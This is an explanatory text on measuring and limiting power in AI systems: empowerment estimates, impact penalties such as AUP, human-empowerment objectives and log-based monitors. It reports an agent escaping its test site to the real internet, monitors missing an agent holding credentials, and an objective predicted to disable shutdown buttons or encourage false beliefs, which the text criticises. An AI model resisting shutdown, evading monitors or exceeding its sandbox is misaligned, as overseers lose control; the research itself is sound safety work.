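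An agent that can exclude an outcome with near-certainty still has a small incentive to seek more power. Suppose the excluded outcome occurs 1% of the time. An agent that only wants to avoid that outcome has a situation worth 0.99, so it would accept any risk below 1% in exchange for absolute power. This limit depends heavily on how reliable the new power is. If the power would prevent the outcome only 99.9% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.9%, and at 99% the agent has nothing to gain. For an excluder that wants a single outcome, power that would secure it 99% of the time lowers the limit only from 66.7% to 66.3%.

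A very capable system might find ways of gaining power that carry less than a 1% risk, so the small incentive could still affect what it does. But other considerations, such as a slight aversion to taking power from people, could easily outweigh that incentive, because the agent that is already 99% safe gains at most 0.01 on its utility scale. The excluder that wants one outcome can gain up to 0.67, so the aversion would have to be about 67 times as strong to stop it.

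## Measuring and limiting power in AI systems

An exact power score requires a complete list of states, actions and probabilities. A researcher can write that list for a raffle with four tickets, but not for an AI system that browses the web. Attempts to measure or limit power in such systems therefore rely on estimates and proxies.

### Estimating empowerment from text

Song and colleagues study language-model agents, which read a description of their surroundings and reply with an action in words. They estimate effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state when the agent acts as it normally does. They score each action by how much it changes the probability of the later state. Suppose an agent at a login page enters the right password half the time. It later reaches an administrator's page with probability 0.4 after the right password and never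 after a wrong one, so its overall probability of reaching the page is 0.2. When it enters the right password and reaches the page, the score is log2(0.4/0.2) = 1 bit.

With text, one cannot simply count how often each state follows each action, because two descriptions of the same position would count as different states. The researchers' method, EELMA, works in three steps:

1. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
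2. Neural networks learn to pick out the observation that really came later from a set that also includes observations from other runs. They do this once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the action together.
3. The average difference between the two resulting scores is the estimate of empowerment.

The researchers checked EELMA on a grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate empowerment directly. When they paraphrased the observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for direct counting.

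They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth site, a shop, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, but simple measures of how much an agent's behaviour varied had even weaker correlations with reward (−0.04 to 0.16).

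Some high empowerment scores came from influence that didn't help with the task, as in the example of the board of useless switches. In a test on a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment but not its success. In a customer-service test where every model failed almost all the tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment scores because they invented invalid commands and got back a wide variety of error messages.

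The most promising safety use of these measures may be to flag when an agent gains access to something. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. Although the estimator was given no information that logging in mattered, it assigned an average of 0.27 bits to typing valid login details and −0.09 to typing invalid ones. (The true quantity cannot be negative, so the negative score is an approximation error.)

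However, the estimate reflects only what an agent tends to do, so this kind of monitor could miss an agent that holds an administrator's password and is waiting to use it.

### Penalizing changes in what an agent can do

An impact penalty reduces an AI system's reward when its actions change what it could do later. The designer does not need to list every kind of damage in advance.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of a state is the highest average of γ^N that any strategy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get there. Without discounting, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. To find the penalty for an action, the agent

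1. works out the reachability of every state after the action;
2. works out what each would have been if it had done nothing at this step;
3. averages the losses over all states, counting any gain as zero.

"Stepwise" means that the agent compares acting with doing nothing at this step. If it instead compared the world with one where it had never acted, then after saving a vase from falling, it could lower its penalty by breaking the vase.

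Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Besides the main reward R, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions. For each one, the agent learns Q, the value it could obtain if it took a given action and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes in either direction:

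penalty = the sum, over auxiliary rewards i, of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|.

The agent then maximizes

R − λ × penalty / scale.

The scale, such as the total value of doing nothing, cancels out the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

The two penalties treat power differently. Suppose an agent is in the boost case and will stay there if it does nothing. The table shows the agent's penalty, without discounting, for an action that moves it to another situation. The four outcomes serve as the states for relative reachability, and getting each one is an auxiliary goal for AUP.

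| The action leads to | Change in POWER, uniform utilities | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute power | +0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Sure choice between outcomes 1 and 2 | +0.07 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Exclusion case | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Equal raffle, no influence | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Relative reachability discourages the agent from closing off options, but not from gaining absolute power. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does discourage gaining absolute power, but its penalty is just as large for gaining a sure choice between two outcomes, which is far less power. AUP also penalizes the agent for giving up influence, so it discourages any action the agent must take to let people switch it off, such as walking to a charger and powering down.

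Turner reported in 2022 that, in early tests, AUP led agents to preserve options in small grid worlds and in harder environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where they still performed well on their intended task. Randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough, even though they contain no information about what the designer wants. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* suggests a reason: if the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few unrelated goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

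*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method: the agent has to learn an optimal value function for every auxiliary reward, the designer has no guidance for choosing λ, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent will do something bad. The paper replaces the value functions with any scoring function the designer chooses, and adjusts λ during use with conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques for keeping error rates near a target. A simple version raises λ by 0.95 after each bad outcome and lowers it by 0.05 after each acceptable one, so λ can stabilize only if about 5% of outcomes are bad.

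A guarantee of this kind limits how often bad outcomes happen, but not how bad each one is, and it requires somebody to recognize bad outcomes. It is therefore better suited to an agent that makes many small mistakes than to one that might seize power once.

Both original penalties also measure what the AI system can do, not what people can do. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can stay reachable while a person loses control over whether they reach it. For instance, if an assistant takes charge of a door and opens it at times it chooses, the room behind it is as reachable as before, but the person no longer controls when they can go in.

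### Combining many people's power

Heitzig and Potham make people's power the objective itself. This requires a way to combine the power of different people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses

P = −log2 of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI),

where I is a person's goal-attainment power in bits. The parameter ξ (xi), which is above zero, sets how strongly the formula favours those with the least power. Someone with no power adds 1 to the sum, however large ξ is, while someone with a great deal of power adds almost nothing. If an AI system can divide 4 bits between two people and ξ is 1, an even split gives P = 1, a split of 3 and 1 gives 0.68, and giving everything to one person gives −0.09.

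The paper proves that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking a person's last bit. When ξ is 1, this protects a person's last bit against gains to one other person, but not to two. For example, when three people can each choose between two goals, taking away one person's choice raises P if the other two end up with more than four goals each. Protecting the last bit against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

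The score also depends on who is included, because adding a person always lowers it. For example, one person with 1 bit gives P = 1, while two such people give P = 0. The paper acknowledges that very large settings are likely to raise problems from population ethics and about who counts as human.

The full objective extends P over time and over uncertain futures, and adds parameters that discourage swings in power and gambles with it. The AI system chooses its actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, rather than always taking the one with the best score. This is because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and maximizing it fully could exploit that omission.

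### Menus and confirmations

The paper derives how such a system would behave in small models. One concerns how many options to offer a person who sometimes presses the wrong button. If the person is w times as likely to press the button they want as any particular other one, the best number of buttons is about

(w − 1)/(ζ − 1).

When w is 9, the best menu length is 8 if ζ is 2, as in the earlier example, and 16 if ζ is 1.5. A system that gives less weight to reliability therefore offers longer menus.

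In another model, a person wants the system to do either A or B, and makes a mistake 10% of the time at each step. Before the person gives an order, the system commits to the number of confirmations it will ask for. If the person fails to confirm, the person starts again. More confirmations catch more mistakes but take longer, and the person discounts delayed outcomes with a discount factor of 0.99.

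| The system acts after | The person's capability for what they want |
|---|---|
| An order alone | 0.891 |
| An order and one confirmation | 0.964 |
| An order and two confirmations | 0.958 |

The system therefore asks the person to confirm once, so the person states the request twice. Someone who minded waiting much less, with a discount factor of 0.9999, would do best with three confirmations.

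The paper also predicts that the system would make binding promises about its behaviour, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond. But the same objective could lead the system to deceive people. If people would cooperate only because they wrongly expected others to cooperate, the system might encourage that false belief, because everyone would then attain more of their goals. The objective also does not limit the system's own power. For example, a system that did research for people might make discoveries that only it understood well enough to use.

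### Pause and destroy buttons

The most controversial prediction concerns switching the system off. In the model, a person has y bits of power with the system's help and x bits without it. The system can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each enabled button adds 1 bit to the person's power because it gives them one more decision. But the system also assigns a probability to the person pressing each button, and pressing one removes the system's help, temporarily for a pause and permanently for destruction.

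*A Fair Objective* concludes that the system will disable the destroy button in most cases. The system will leave the pause button on unless it expects the person to press the button too often or its own help is worth too much. For large x and y, the paper's condition for allowing a pause is roughly that the product of the probability of being paused, γ, and the bits of help y − x is below 1.

This condition seems too generous. To calculate the system's reward, the derivation raises the number of bits to a power, but the paper's definition raises 2 to a multiple of the number of bits. With ξ and the parameter that discourages swings in power both equal to 1, the definition gives 2^(y − x) − 1 in place of y − x. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99.

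| Bits of power the system's help adds | Pause button stays on, by the paper's condition | Pause button stays on, by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | always |
| 3 | if the chance of a pause is below 34% | if it is below 14% |
| 10 | if it is below 10% | if it is below 0.1% |

The destroy button stays in place only if the system expects almost no one to press it. With 3 bits of help and a person who almost never pauses the system, the chance of destruction at each step must be below 0.25% under the paper's condition and below about 0.03% under the definition.

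The paper questions whether refusing destruction is clearly undesirable, since the system would refuse only when doing so increases people's power as measured by the objective. This argument has some merit, because it may be reasonable to prevent one angry visitor from destroying a system that a hospital depends on. But people can prevent that by controlling who has access to the button, without letting the system decide whether the button works.

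The prediction is harder to accept because the system relies on its own estimate of how much it helps. People are most likely to want to destroy a system when they think its model of the world is wrong, and a system that overestimates its usefulness will be too reluctant to let them. The same problem affects the pause button, because if a system expects people to start pausing it frequently, it has a reason to disable the button when they most want to use it.

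The result depends partly on the assumption that a destroyed system can't be replaced. If people could install another one the next day, destroying the first would cause little more than a pause, and the system would have less reason to prevent it. The paper also suggests making the system assume that it may become corrupted and start to reduce people's power. This could give it a reason to keep a destroy button working, but the strength of that reason would depend on the risk of corruption its designers chose.

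Heitzig and Potham offer only a "cautious assessment" that such an objective might be safer than maximizing utility directly, and the later paper calls for independent attempts to break it. Until then, a designer who wants people to be able to stop a system would do better to make that a fixed requirement than to rely on the objective to produce it.

### Assistants trained to empower their users

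In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler version of this idea to train language models that suggest code to a programmer. Their method, Empower, assumes that text a language model can easily predict gives its writer little influence over what comes next. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

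The method creates training examples by taking a starting point in a program and finding the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold. If each word or symbol has probability 0.95, a threshold of 0.8 allows four of them, since 0.95⁴ is 0.81 and 0.95⁵ is 0.77. The assistant learns to write only that much. The method doesn't need human ratings and doesn't infer what the programmer is trying to build.

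In tests with simulated programmers on 554 competition problems, the assistants trained with Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on fixed-length continuations. Eighteen people then tried one assistant trained with Empower and one untrained assistant limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
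| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less, but the study is weaker evidence that the assistant gave them more power. Its suggestions were about half as long, which may explain much of the preference. The training signal also measures how predictable text is, rather than what the programmer can do afterwards. For example, a default setting that exposes a customer database may be easy to predict, but the programmer would still want to make that decision personally.

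The usual alternative is to train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several responses people would like best. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether this discourages responses that could disempower users. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit such responses, drew several answers to each from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The model sometimes gave the highest score to a potentially disempowering answer when a harmless one was available. Because the prompts do not represent ordinary use, the test does not show how often this happens in practice. The results suggest that training on what people like in the moment will not reliably protect their power, and the researchers argue for explicitly including empowerment in preference models.

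The experiments with bystanders on small grids showed that empowering the user can still harm others. In some layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent such harm by training an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals with the new assistant.

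A sum also doesn't reflect how power is distributed. The total is the same whether the user has 3 bits and the bystander none, or each has 1.5. Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ at 1 scores these cases at −0.17 and 0.5, so an assistant using it would protect the bystander more, probably at a greater loss to the user. Either approach requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

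### Monitoring users' power from interaction logs

Once a system is in use, its operators could check whether people can still get what they want from it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that an interaction carries about the person's goal, that operators can estimate from logs. It requires only two averages:

- p, the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing;
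- K, the average number of goals that an interaction satisfies, whether or not anyone intended them, out of a list of N possible goals.

If outcomes had nothing to do with what people wanted, a person would attain their goal with probability q = K/N. The bound measures how far the real success rate is from this chance rate:

goal revelation ≥ p × log2(p/q) + (1 − p) × log2[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Unlike the floor from attainment, it allows one interaction to satisfy several goals. The table gives examples with ten possible goals, for which revelation is at most 3.32 bits.

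| Share of people who attain their goal | Average number of goals satisfied | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.02 bits |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.77 bits |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1.5 | 0.23 bits |
| 90% | 9 | 0 bits |

A fall from the first row to the second would be a warning to operators that users are losing control. In the last row, most people get what they want, but only because the system gives everyone a result that satisfies nearly every goal. The fourth row shows why operators must also check whether p is above q. A system that always denies people what they want reveals something about their goals, as the scrambled interface did.

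To compute the bound, operators have to divide the logs into separate interactions, list the goals, and record which goals each interaction satisfied. Software can do the recording for precisely defined goals, such as "the file was saved before the program closed". Operators also need to know which goal each person was pursuing, which is harder. If they infer the goal from the result, p will be too high, because every result will look like a success.

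The theorem also assumes that all goals on the list are equally common. In practice, people may stop asking for things the system does not help with. The share of successes would then stay high while the range of goals people pursue shrinks, so operators would need to track how often each goal appears in the logs as well as how often people attain it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the bound as a monitor, not as a training signal, because rewarding a system for a measurement makes the measurement unreliable. A system trained to raise the bound could steer people towards easy goals or influence how they report what they wanted. It could also raise the bound by consistently failing people, since the bound rises again when the success rate falls below chance.
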